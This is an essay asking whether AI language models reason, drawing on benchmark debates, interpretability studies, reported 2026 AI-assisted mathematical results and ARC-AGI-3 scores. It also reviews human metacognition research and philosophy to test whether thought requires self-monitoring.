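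A quick reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed the model Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen, who later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Two of its objections still deserve an answer. The first is that the test counted models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, which are those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three. The second is that models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, and sometimes stopped because the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote one.

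The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) reran the tests with only solvable river crossings, and models then solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The objection about length is weaker. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000, at roughly ten tokens a move. Models in the same study still failed at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to work in stages. Writing a program that solves the puzzle isn't strong evidence of reasoning, since it is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall.

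Small error rates also add up over long solutions. A model that applied the correct rule 99.9% of the time would complete a 1,023-move solution without error only about 36% of the time (0.999^1023). Such slips explain much of the failure, but not all of it, because models sometimes made their first mistake earlier on a large puzzle than on a smaller one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves, sampled several answers for each move and chose among them by vote. With a small, inexpensive model, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This shows that a model can follow a rule reliably under supervision, but not that it can find one, because people had supplied both the strategy and the voting scheme.

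For newer models, problems without a known answer and games without stated rules are more informative tests. But it helps to look first at the steps inside a model, which accuracy scores don't measure.

### Tracing the steps inside a model

Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute model that roughly reproduces Haiku's computation but is made of more readable features. They traced how these features influenced one another, then tested their findings by altering activations in the original model.

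The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it might have associated with Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The step from a state to its capital therefore worked on another case, as the definition of reasoning requires. They also found a link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so both association and two-step inference contributed to the answer.

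The same research traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer at about 92. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The features for the last digit were also active in quite different texts, such as one where the model had to predict the year a numbered journal volume appeared. A memorised list of sums is unlikely to explain why the same features were active in both tasks.

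The researchers got a satisfying picture from these traces for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network leaves part of the original computation unexplained. The examples show that a model can take such steps, but not how often it does.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) concludes that several open models, including Llama 3, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. The researchers examined individual neurons and found that many of the important ones followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between about 150 and 180, and others responded to particular remainders or digit patterns. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell mainly on the problems to which that rule applied.

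Networks can also replace a memorised table with a general rule. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", which a researcher discovered after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later it suddenly starts to get the new ones right, typically while its internal complexity falls. Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues worked out what had happened in one small network for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, from 30% of the possible pairs. It came to represent each number as an angle and to add angles with a school identity:

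cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w sets how far round the circle each hour lies. One rule covers all 12,769 pairs, including those not in the network's training data. But this was a tiny network trained on a single task, and training puts less pressure on a large language model to perfect any one rule.

### Whether heuristics can count as reasoning

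Claude doesn't add by the method taught at school, but requiring that method for reasoning seems too strict, because people who add in their heads also estimate, round and adjust. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think or reason like humans. The addition circuit supports her view that AI differs from humans, but a different method can still count as reasoning.

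A better test is how many cases the heuristics cover together. For 36 + 59, one path estimates 92 and the other gives a final digit of 5, and the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Combining the two paths this way gives the right answer for any sum, provided the estimate is off by less than 5, so together they amount to an algorithm even though neither is enough alone. By contrast, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is useful only in that range, and a model that depends on many such neurons will fail wherever too few of them apply.

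A bag of heuristics therefore differs from reasoning partly in degree. It meets the definition if its heuristics jointly work on nearly all new cases, but not if they fail when a problem includes an irrelevant detail, such as that some kiwis are small. Anyone who also requires a reasoner to know *why* its steps work is adding self-monitoring to the definition, and needs to argue for that.

### Mathematics that nobody could have memorised

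An altered problem still resembles the original, so a stronger test is a problem that nobody had solved when the model was trained. By late 2026 there were many examples.

On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In a linear-time algorithm, the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. One existing algorithm came extremely close to linear time and another reached it by making random choices, but reaching it without randomness had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers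 verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

Three days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs found the proof valid.

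A result from October may be the clearest case against recall. The exponential-time hypothesis states that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time exponential in the number of variables n, at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Since 1999, researchers had assumed the hypothesis to derive many other results. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI proved it false with an algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), apart from a smaller factor. A system that echoed its training text would have been more likely to repeat the assumption than to refute it. Computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, so the refutation contained ideas that people could extract and improve.

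These proofs often recombine known techniques, as a sceptic can point out. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Aaronson writes that both proofs seem to compress the problem and then finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". But working out how a known technique applies to an unsolved problem is a large part of what mathematicians do, and it fits the definition of reasoning well.

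Some of the constructions are unfamiliar even to specialists. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. In her first reaction to OpenAI's proof, on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), she says that it uses a new code, built by a strange recursive construction, instead of the ones known in the field. Finding a proof is evidently a separate skill from explaining it. Moshkovitz also calls the paper horribly written, with citations that are often irrelevant. Alpöge's attempt to turn his proof into prose was no easier to read. It passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him as calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

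### Mass generation and human selection

Discarding failed attempts with a program such as Lean helps, but it can't fully explain the correct proofs, even if companies generate enormous numbers of attempts. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and each step offers just two choices, there are about 10^301 possible sequences, far too many to try. The same kind of arithmetic shows that nobody could build Block's lookup machine.

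A checker such as Lean can also reject invalid steps one at a time, but this cuts the number of attempts far less than it would if Lean could also identify which valid steps are useful. At any point in a proof, endless valid steps lead nowhere, such as adding zero to both sides of an equation. The system that proposes steps must therefore favour promising ones without having a solution to copy.

A finished proof is, however, weak evidence that the model can judge its own work, because Lean's checker catches errors the model would otherwise have to catch itself. A mathematician who submitted every idea to an infallible referee could likewise be brilliant and still have no sense of when she was wrong.

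Some results involved much more human help than others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved substantial help and is best regarded as joint work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of more than 370 results, most of them from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge directed the search, which began in a simpler area of mathematics and moved to one where combining two ideas looked possible. By his account, Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end.

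Two smaller papers from November 2026 describe other divisions of labour. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the initial algorithm, and the human authors replaced parts of it with simpler ones. For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), the researchers had already shown how to find nearly all of the k trees they wanted in a network when GPT-6 Astra suggested that they could get all k and proposed an approach. Their final proof had a substantially different structure, so the model contributed a correct conjecture and prompted further work more than it supplied a proof.

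People also choose which results to publish. A list of 370 successes doesn't include the failed attempts, so it is a poor guide to how often the model succeeds. Selection could explain lucky guesses on a multiple-choice exam, but not a long valid proof, because the model would have to guess correctly at every step. The minimum-spanning-tree algorithm is therefore good evidence that a model can reason, even if 6.2 Astra failed at a hundred other problems.

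### Games with no instructions

Mathematics has a vast written literature, and a model may benefit from having read nearly all of it. Such reading helps less on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test puts a system into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out what its actions do and form a plan.

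At the launch in March 2026, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1%. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% was the first perfect score.

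| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | no score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed how much the harness matters. One setting preserved the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories so that it could continue. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

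Constantin's title is therefore partly true but overstated. Neither July setting gives the model a game's rules, and a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. The adapted scores show what a model can do when it remembers its own work well, but even without that help, 70.3% is far above a score of under 1%.

The notes also give some idea of how Astra plays. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's description of one game, in which the model recorded the position of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and matched operations to exact controls. ARC Prize called this the most precise symbolic model of new environments it had seen. Unlike a list of earlier moves, such a record would be useful on later levels. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, finds the result impressive, but says the key question is how robust the ability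 is and that too little is known about how the system works.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, has a deeper objection to reading much into high scores. Developers can give a system skill at a task by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge, as they did with chess programs that beat every human player and could do nothing else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, rather than as skill itself. By that definition, a system that needs a million examples to learn what a child learns from five is less intelligent than the child, even if they end up equally skilled.

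Within a single game, the new models learn efficiently. According to the ARC Prize post that Marcus quotes, GPT-6 Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. A model looks much less efficient when its earlier training is counted, because it has trained on far more text than anyone could read. The test games are unpublished, so a model can't memorise their solutions, but developers had months after the launch to train models on similar games.

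GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize. High scores don't always need the largest models, though. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning systems can run offline.

Chollet's distinction is a good reason not to infer human-like intelligence from a score of 100%, but a weaker reason to deny that the model reasons. A student who needs ten times as many lessons as her classmates to learn algebra learns inefficiently, but if she can then solve equations she has never seen, she isn't reciting answers.

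## Human metacognition, and whether thought requires it

A student who can solve new equations may still be a poor judge of which ones she got right, because solving an equation and judging the solution are different abilities. The argument from missing doubt links the two by assuming that anything that does not monitor itself does not think. If this is true of minds in general, it must be true of people. Since the 1960s, psychologists have been measuring how people monitor themselves.

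### The feeling of knowing

Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still feel sure that she would recognise it. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) tested whether such feelings are accurate. In two small experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, people predicted whether they would recognise answers they had failed to recall. Their predictions were fairly accurate, so people can judge to some extent whether something is in their memory even when they can't retrieve it.

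Hart proposed that an internal monitor surveys memory and detects whether the answer is stored there. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) instead proposes that the feeling of knowing depends on how much partial information comes to mind, such as the first letter of the name or a scene from a film. This information is usually correct, so the feeling is usually correct too. In another paper from the same year, Koriat (1995) concludes that people "have no direct knowledge of their own knowledge". When their memory is inaccurate, their feeling of knowing will be too.

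When asked for the capital of Australia, for example, many people probably think of Sydney, which is wrong. They may feel sure they know the answer because they know so much about Sydney, such as its harbour and its opera house.

### Confidence built from agreement

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, applies a similar idea to confidence in an answer. Someone choosing between two answers thinks of a handful of considerations, which may be reasons, associations, images or hunches, and picks the answer that most of them support. The more these considerations agree, the more confident she is. When she rates her confidence, she relies on traces of the process, such as how much conflict she felt and how long she took, rather than going through the considerations again.

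Suppose that people draw seven considerations at random from a shared pool, and that 70% of the pool favours answer A. The probability that at least four of the seven favour A is

Σ C(7, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(7−k) ≈ 0.87, for k from 4 to 7

so 87% of people choose A. On average, about 5.2 of their seven considerations support their choice. The 13% who choose B have only about 4.3 on their side. People who give the common answer should therefore be more confident than people who give the uncommon one, *whichever answer is right*.

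Koriat found that people were more confident in answers that most others also gave. When 41 people answered 105 general-knowledge questions, their confidence averaged 70.9% in majority answers and 64.6% in minority answers. In another experiment, 100 people matched pairs of opposites in unfamiliar languages with their English meanings. To separate popularity from correctness, Koriat included many pairs that most people would get wrong. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong matches than in their right ones.

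The model also explains an odd earlier result. People who had never heard a language could tell, to some extent, which of their guesses about it were right. They matched 53.6% of pairs correctly when they called the match a wild guess, and 65.9% when they thought it reasonably likely to be right. According to Koriat (2024), confidence monitors the reliability of choices and not directly their accuracy, meaning that it estimates whether the person would choose the same answer again. It still tracked accuracy here because people share associations between sounds and meanings, and those associations are right more often than not.

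Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that computer scientists independently arrived at a similar measure for language models, the agreement among repeated answers. But Steyvers and Peters also note a likely difference between humans and models. Researchers usually think human confidence involves a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the internal states that led to the answer. A model may not form one unless its design includes one or someone prompts it to evaluate itself.

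### How often people are sure and wrong

People's confidence in their answers helps predict whether they are right, but it is often too high. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise typical results from experiments in which people answered questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

| Stated probability of being right | Answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 60% |
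| 90% | about 75% |
| 100% | about 80% |

The people who said they were certain meant it, since they were willing to bet money on their answers. In a more recent survey by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, respondents who were 100% sure were wrong 15% of the time.

People do even worse when they estimate quantities. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed experiments in which people gave a range they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value. Only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but between 20% and 50% did.

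Some of the overconfidence reflects the experimenters' choice of questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Most people get this wrong, and nobody can be well calibrated on a quiz full of such questions. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on hard sets of questions but underconfident on easy ones, where they got more than about three quarters right. Still, Lichtenstein and colleagues call the bias towards narrow ranges nearly universal, so the choice of questions is probably not the whole explanation.

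Practice with quick feedback seems to improve calibration. Weather forecasters, who put probabilities on their forecasts every day and soon find out whether it rained, are quite well calibrated. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that bridge experts and oddsmakers also show little overconfidence. Expertise without such feedback helps less. According to *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident overall than non-experts, but at least as confident when they chose a wrong answer.

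People also ignore things they know. In an experiment Koriat describes, learners predicted they would remember about the same number of word pairs whether they expected a test immediately, in a week or in a year, although they surely knew that people forget. In another experiment, people who had to list four reasons for an answer ended up less confident than people who had to list one, apparently because the difficulty of finding a fourth reason affected their confidence more than the extra support did.

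These results show that thinking doesn't require *accurate* self-monitoring. Someone who is certain that potatoes come from Ireland has no doubt to express, but nobody would say she hadn't thought about the question. Thinking may still require some self-monitoring, even if it is inaccurate, because a person with a misleading sense of confidence is still monitoring her answers.

### Children who ask for help before they can say "I don't know"

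Young children think, and they monitor themselves earlier than you would guess from what they say. In many experiments they claim to know things that they don't, which can make them look like a counterexample to the weaker requirement.

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested eighty 20-month-olds. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box. On some trials a curtain blocked the infant's view, so the infant could only guess. Half the infants had learned that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing.

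When infants who could ask for help pointed to a box, they chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 56% for infants who could not ask. They asked for help more often after longer delays and when the curtain had blocked their view. Both groups pointed to the right box on about the same share of all trials, but the group that could ask for help made fewer mistakes. We would expect this if infants asked for help when they were likely to be wrong. If they had just been more motivated, they should also have given more correct answers.

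Goupil and colleagues also considered whether the infants had merely learned to avoid difficult trials, a common objection in research on animals. They think this is unlikely, because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and requests for help did not become more common as the session went on. Fourteen of the forty infants who could ask for help never did, and they were no more accurate than the group that could not ask.

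*Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* reports experimental evidence that even infants as young as 12 months estimate confidence in their decisions and register their own errors.

Children learn to put their ignorance into words later, and whether they do so depends on the situation. In a standard test, an adult shows a child several toys, then hides one in a box without letting the child see which. Children up to about six often say they know what is in the box. But *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* found that children who overstated their knowledge this way conveyed their ignorance more accurately when they had to inform someone else, by declining to answer or gesturing that they were unsure.

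Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, gave children a reason to admit ignorance. A partner had to identify a hidden toy animal to win a sticker and relied on the child's advice. The child looked at the toy through either a clear or a blurry window. When the partner asked directly whether the child knew, three-year-olds admitted ignorance on 81% of trials with the blurry window and under 2% with the clear one. When the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked instead, they did so on 45% of the blurry trials. Meyer and colleagues call the evidence on what caused the improvement mixed, so having a partner who needed help may not fully explain it.

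Many young children who failed to say "I don't know" could still judge their own ignorance, though for several decades researchers had good reason to think they couldn't. In people, at least, not expressing doubt is therefore poor evidence that someone isn't monitoring their own knowledge.

### Three claims about monitoring and thought

None of this shows whether people could think if they had no self-monitoring at all. Someone who says that thinking requires it could mean any of three things:

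- Nothing can think without monitoring its own thinking.
- A creature can think without monitoring itself, but can't have reflective knowledge, which includes a grasp of how well founded its beliefs are.
- Self-monitoring makes a thinker more reliable, but neither thought nor knowledge requires it.

The argument from missing doubt depends on the claim that all thought requires self-monitoring. If only reflective knowledge required it, an unmonitored answer could still be the result of thinking, and the speaker could even know it in an ordinary sense.

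### Inquiry that begins in doubt

American pragmatist philosophers gave doubt a central place in thinking. In his 1877 essay *The Fixation of Belief*, Peirce describes doubt as an "uneasy and dissatisfied state from which we struggle to free ourselves", and he calls the struggle inquiry. Inquiry ends in belief, a calm state that disposes us to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. Peirce thought that merely phrasing a sentence as a question doesn't create real doubt, and that real inquiry requires real doubt, so a creature that never doubted would never inquire.

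John Dewey developed a similar view in *How We Think* (1910). He imagines a traveller who comes to a fork in an unfamiliar road. While the road was clear she could just walk, but now she has to stop, look for evidence and work out which branch to take. Dewey argues that reflective thinking begins in such a "forked-road situation".

Both descriptions are convincing accounts of deliberate inquiry, but neither philosopher applies his to all thought. In Peirce's account, a person with a settled belief acts on it without feeling any doubt, and also draws conclusions by habit. He considers such a habit good if it generally leads from true premises to true conclusions, whether or not the reasoner has examined it. Dewey begins his book by distinguishing reflective thought, the subject of his account, from several broader senses of "thought", including beliefs that people absorb without considering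 the grounds for them.

Doubt also differs from self-monitoring. The traveller is unsure about the roads, but she may not be thinking about her own mind. To monitor herself, she would have to estimate how good her judgement of the roads is. Peirce compares doubt to the irritation of a nerve, which can set off a reaction without being noticed. Doubt might likewise start a search in a creature that doesn't know it is in doubt.

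### Davidson on belief and error

Donald Davidson, a philosopher of mind and language, defended something much closer to the claim about all thought. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he argued roughly as follows:

1. To have a belief, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must grasp the difference between true and false belief, and so must have the concept of belief.
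3. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have the concept of belief.

Therefore a creature without language has no beliefs. Since Davidson held that other thoughts depend on beliefs, it has no thoughts either.

A later essay, "Rational Animals", supports this with the example of surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then finds the pocket empty. To be surprised in Davidson's sense, he has to be aware that the world differs from what he had believed, so he must have some idea of what a belief is. The blog Notes from the Wired quotes Davidson's conclusion that "in order to think, one must have the concept of a thought". *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes the result as the claim that only creatures in communication with others can think.

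The infant experiments challenge the first step of the argument. Infants who ask for help when they are likely to be wrong respond to the possibility of error before they can talk about beliefs. Davidson could answer that responding to error is not the same as understanding it. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature without a concept of a mistake. The disagreement is therefore about whether belief requires a concept of error or only a flexible ability to detect and correct errors.

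The requirement that a thinker have the concept of belief looks too strong. Children typically begin to pass standard tests of false belief at around four. But if a two-year-old goes to the cupboard where her mother keeps the biscuits, finds it empty and looks on the table, the natural explanation is that she believed the biscuits were in the cupboard and has changed her mind. Davidson allowed that such explanations are useful but denied that they are literally true of creatures without language. He therefore needs another account of why they work so well for young children.

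Even if Davidson is right, his argument isn't enough to support the critics' conclusion. He requires thinkers to understand that beliefs can be false, but they don't have to check any particular belief. An adult who names Canberra as Australia's capital without reflection meets this condition just as fully as one who first considers Sydney.

### Reflection and the regress

Hilary Kornblith, in *On Reflection* (2012), argues that philosophers expect far too much of self-examination. Suppose a belief is acceptable only if the believer has reflected on it and judged it well founded. That judgement is another belief, so she has to reflect on it too, then on the resulting judgement, and so on. If she may stop at a belief she hasn't examined, then some unexamined beliefs are acceptable, and we need a reason why the original belief could not have been one of them.

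Kornblith uses the regress argument against theories of knowledge and reasoning, but it applies just as well to thought. If every thought needed another thought to monitor it, nobody could complete a thought.

His other objection is empirical. Psychologists have found that people often make up their reasons without realising it, even though reflection feels like looking at those reasons directly. Reflection can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate. Koriat's experiments suggest how this might happen. A person who asks herself whether Sydney is really the capital of Australia will probably draw on the same associations that made her think so. Because these again support the same answer, she will feel surer.

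This is a good argument against treating reflection as an independent check, but it doesn't show that reflection is useless. If reflection always went wrong in this way, weather forecasters could not have become well calibrated.

A defender of the claim about all thought can avoid the regress by saying that the monitor doesn't have to think. It might be a simpler process that produces a feeling of ease or difficulty. Joëlle Proust argues in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013) that a creature can evaluate how well its mental activity is going without having concepts such as belief or knowledge. For example, a feeling that something is on the tip of the tongue encourages a person to keep searching her memory, and she needn't form any belief about her beliefs.

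Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, gives such feelings a similar role. Unconscious, automatic processes produce the feeling, which a person can then use to decide what to do. Meyer and colleagues likewise distinguish the *procedural* metacognition of infants and animals, which respond differently when they lack information, from the *declarative* metacognition of a child who can represent the fact that she doesn't know.

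Proust's account counts against Davidson, because it allows creatures without language to monitor their own thinking. But it also makes the claim that all thought requires metacognition more plausible, since having a feeling requires much less than having a concept. Peter Carruthers disputes that these feelings count as metacognition. He has argued that an animal avoiding a difficult choice may only be anxious about a bad outcome, without evaluating anything in its own mind. If he is right, fewer creatures monitor their own thinking than Proust believes, and anyone who holds that thought requires such monitoring must conclude that fewer creatures think.

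### Animal and reflective knowledge

In Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge, self-monitoring is important, but thought does not depend on it. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot can hit the target by luck, as when one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. It is "apt" if it hits *because* of the archer's skill. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence.

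Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. People have it too, for example when they see that it is raining. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt grasp that one's belief is apt. Elsewhere he illustrates the difference with a huntress who must both choose her shots and make them. She may shoot superbly but judge poorly which targets are within her range.

This makes the claim about reflective knowledge true mostly by definition, and leaves open how much reflective knowledge is worth. Kornblith thinks philosophers overrate it, because a judgement about one's own reliability comes from another mental process and helps only if that process is reliable. The studies of overconfidence support him to some extent. In Sosa's terms, someone who is certain of a wrong answer misjudges her range as well as missing the target.

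In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa also describes an eye test in which a patient reads smaller and smaller letters until he feels that he is only guessing. He might still get the letters right far more often than chance. Sosa grants that the patient has a kind of animal knowledge, although the patient wouldn't affirm his answers as his considered judgement.

### Seeing without knowing that one sees

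Real patients provide a more extreme version of the eye test. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people blind in part of their visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who said he saw nothing in the blind area. When they pressed him to guess, he could point to lights there and distinguish lines at different angles much better than chance. He was surprised by how well he had done. Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight.

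Other researchers have used bets to measure confidence in blindsight. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked a patient known as G.Y. to say whether something had appeared in his blind area, and to bet high or low on each answer. He was right about 70% of the time, so he would have made the most money by always betting high. But he bet high on only about half of his correct answers.

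These results show that people can make accurate visual judgements without being appropriately confident in them. Researchers disagree about how far the patients lack awareness. Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that they have severely degraded conscious vision but set a very high standard for reporting it as seeing.

Blindsight is also weaker evidence about thought than about perception. D.B. was choosing among a few options that the experimenters had given him, and blindsight patients rarely use what is in the blind area without prompting. A thirsty patient, for example, doesn't reach for a glass of water there. Someone who holds that all thought requires metacognition could say that the guesses are not thoughts, and would become thoughts only if the patient could use them in planning and reasoning. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the use of information the test for thinking, and monitoring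 is only one such use.

### Damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex

In blindsight, vision is damaged along with confidence. A better test case would be a person whose performance is intact and only her ability to judge it is damaged. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) came close to this by studying seven patients who had had surgery for tumours or epilepsy and had lost tissue in the anterior prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead. It compared them with 11 patients with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 people with no brain damage.

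In one task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the circle with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In the other, they studied a list of 50 words, then picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs and again rated their confidence. They did 200 trials of each task.

All three groups chose the right circle about 65% of the time, but this shows little by itself because the software adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone near the same accuracy. A better comparison is the difference in dots each group needed to reach that accuracy. Patients with prefrontal damage needed about 3.7 dots and people without damage about 3.5, so the patients perceived the dots about as well as anyone else.

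Fleming and colleagues then measured how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, compared with that of an ideal observer with the same ability at the task. A score of 1 means the person did as well as the ideal observer.

| Group | Judging dots | Remembering words |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No brain damage | 0.88 | 1.09 |

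The patients with prefrontal damage were about half as good as the other groups at judging their own perception, but they judged their memory normally. Their average confidence was also normal, but they doubted their answers on the wrong trials, so nobody could have detected the problem from average confidence alone.

The group was small, and in several patients the damage extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex. Judging confidence about dots may also be harder than judging confidence about words, though Fleming and colleagues think this explanation less likely. Other research supports the same conclusion. In *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, Fleming and Dolan (2012) concluded from research on memory and decisions that the accuracy of self-judgement can vary separately from performance. In *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal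 Cortex*, Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) connect monkeys' judgements of their own memory to particular prefrontal areas. Researchers who work with monkeys can choose which area to disable, unlike surgeons treating a tumour.

Performance can also suffer while monitoring stays accurate. The patients with temporal lobe damage had poorer verbal recall on a separate test than the people without damage, but their confidence was about as accurate. The evidence on Alzheimer's disease is less consistent. *Thinking about thinking* links the disease to problems judging one's memory that are independent of the memory problems themselves. Some studies found that patients had better insight than their performance would suggest, while others found worse.

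If judgement required monitoring, damage to monitoring should have damaged the patients' judgements too, and it didn't. But a score of 0.46 is well above zero, and the patients still monitored their memory. The results therefore show that good judgement can continue when monitoring is poor, but not whether it could continue without any.

### Experts who don't deliberate

Experts often act well without stopping to consider what they are doing. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe a demonstration they arranged with the chess master Julio Kaplan. Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second, and he still did better than his opponent.

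Kaplan must have had little attention left to check his moves, so skilled play does not seem to require deliberate checking. But this was an informal test of one player. Some of his moves may have come more from recall than from reasoning, since masters know thousands of patterns. Adding numbers also would not have stopped him from automatically sensing that a position looked wrong.

In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes an expert whose skill depended on such a sense. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire didn't react to the water as he expected, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He couldn't say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor they had been standing on collapsed because the main fire was in the basement.

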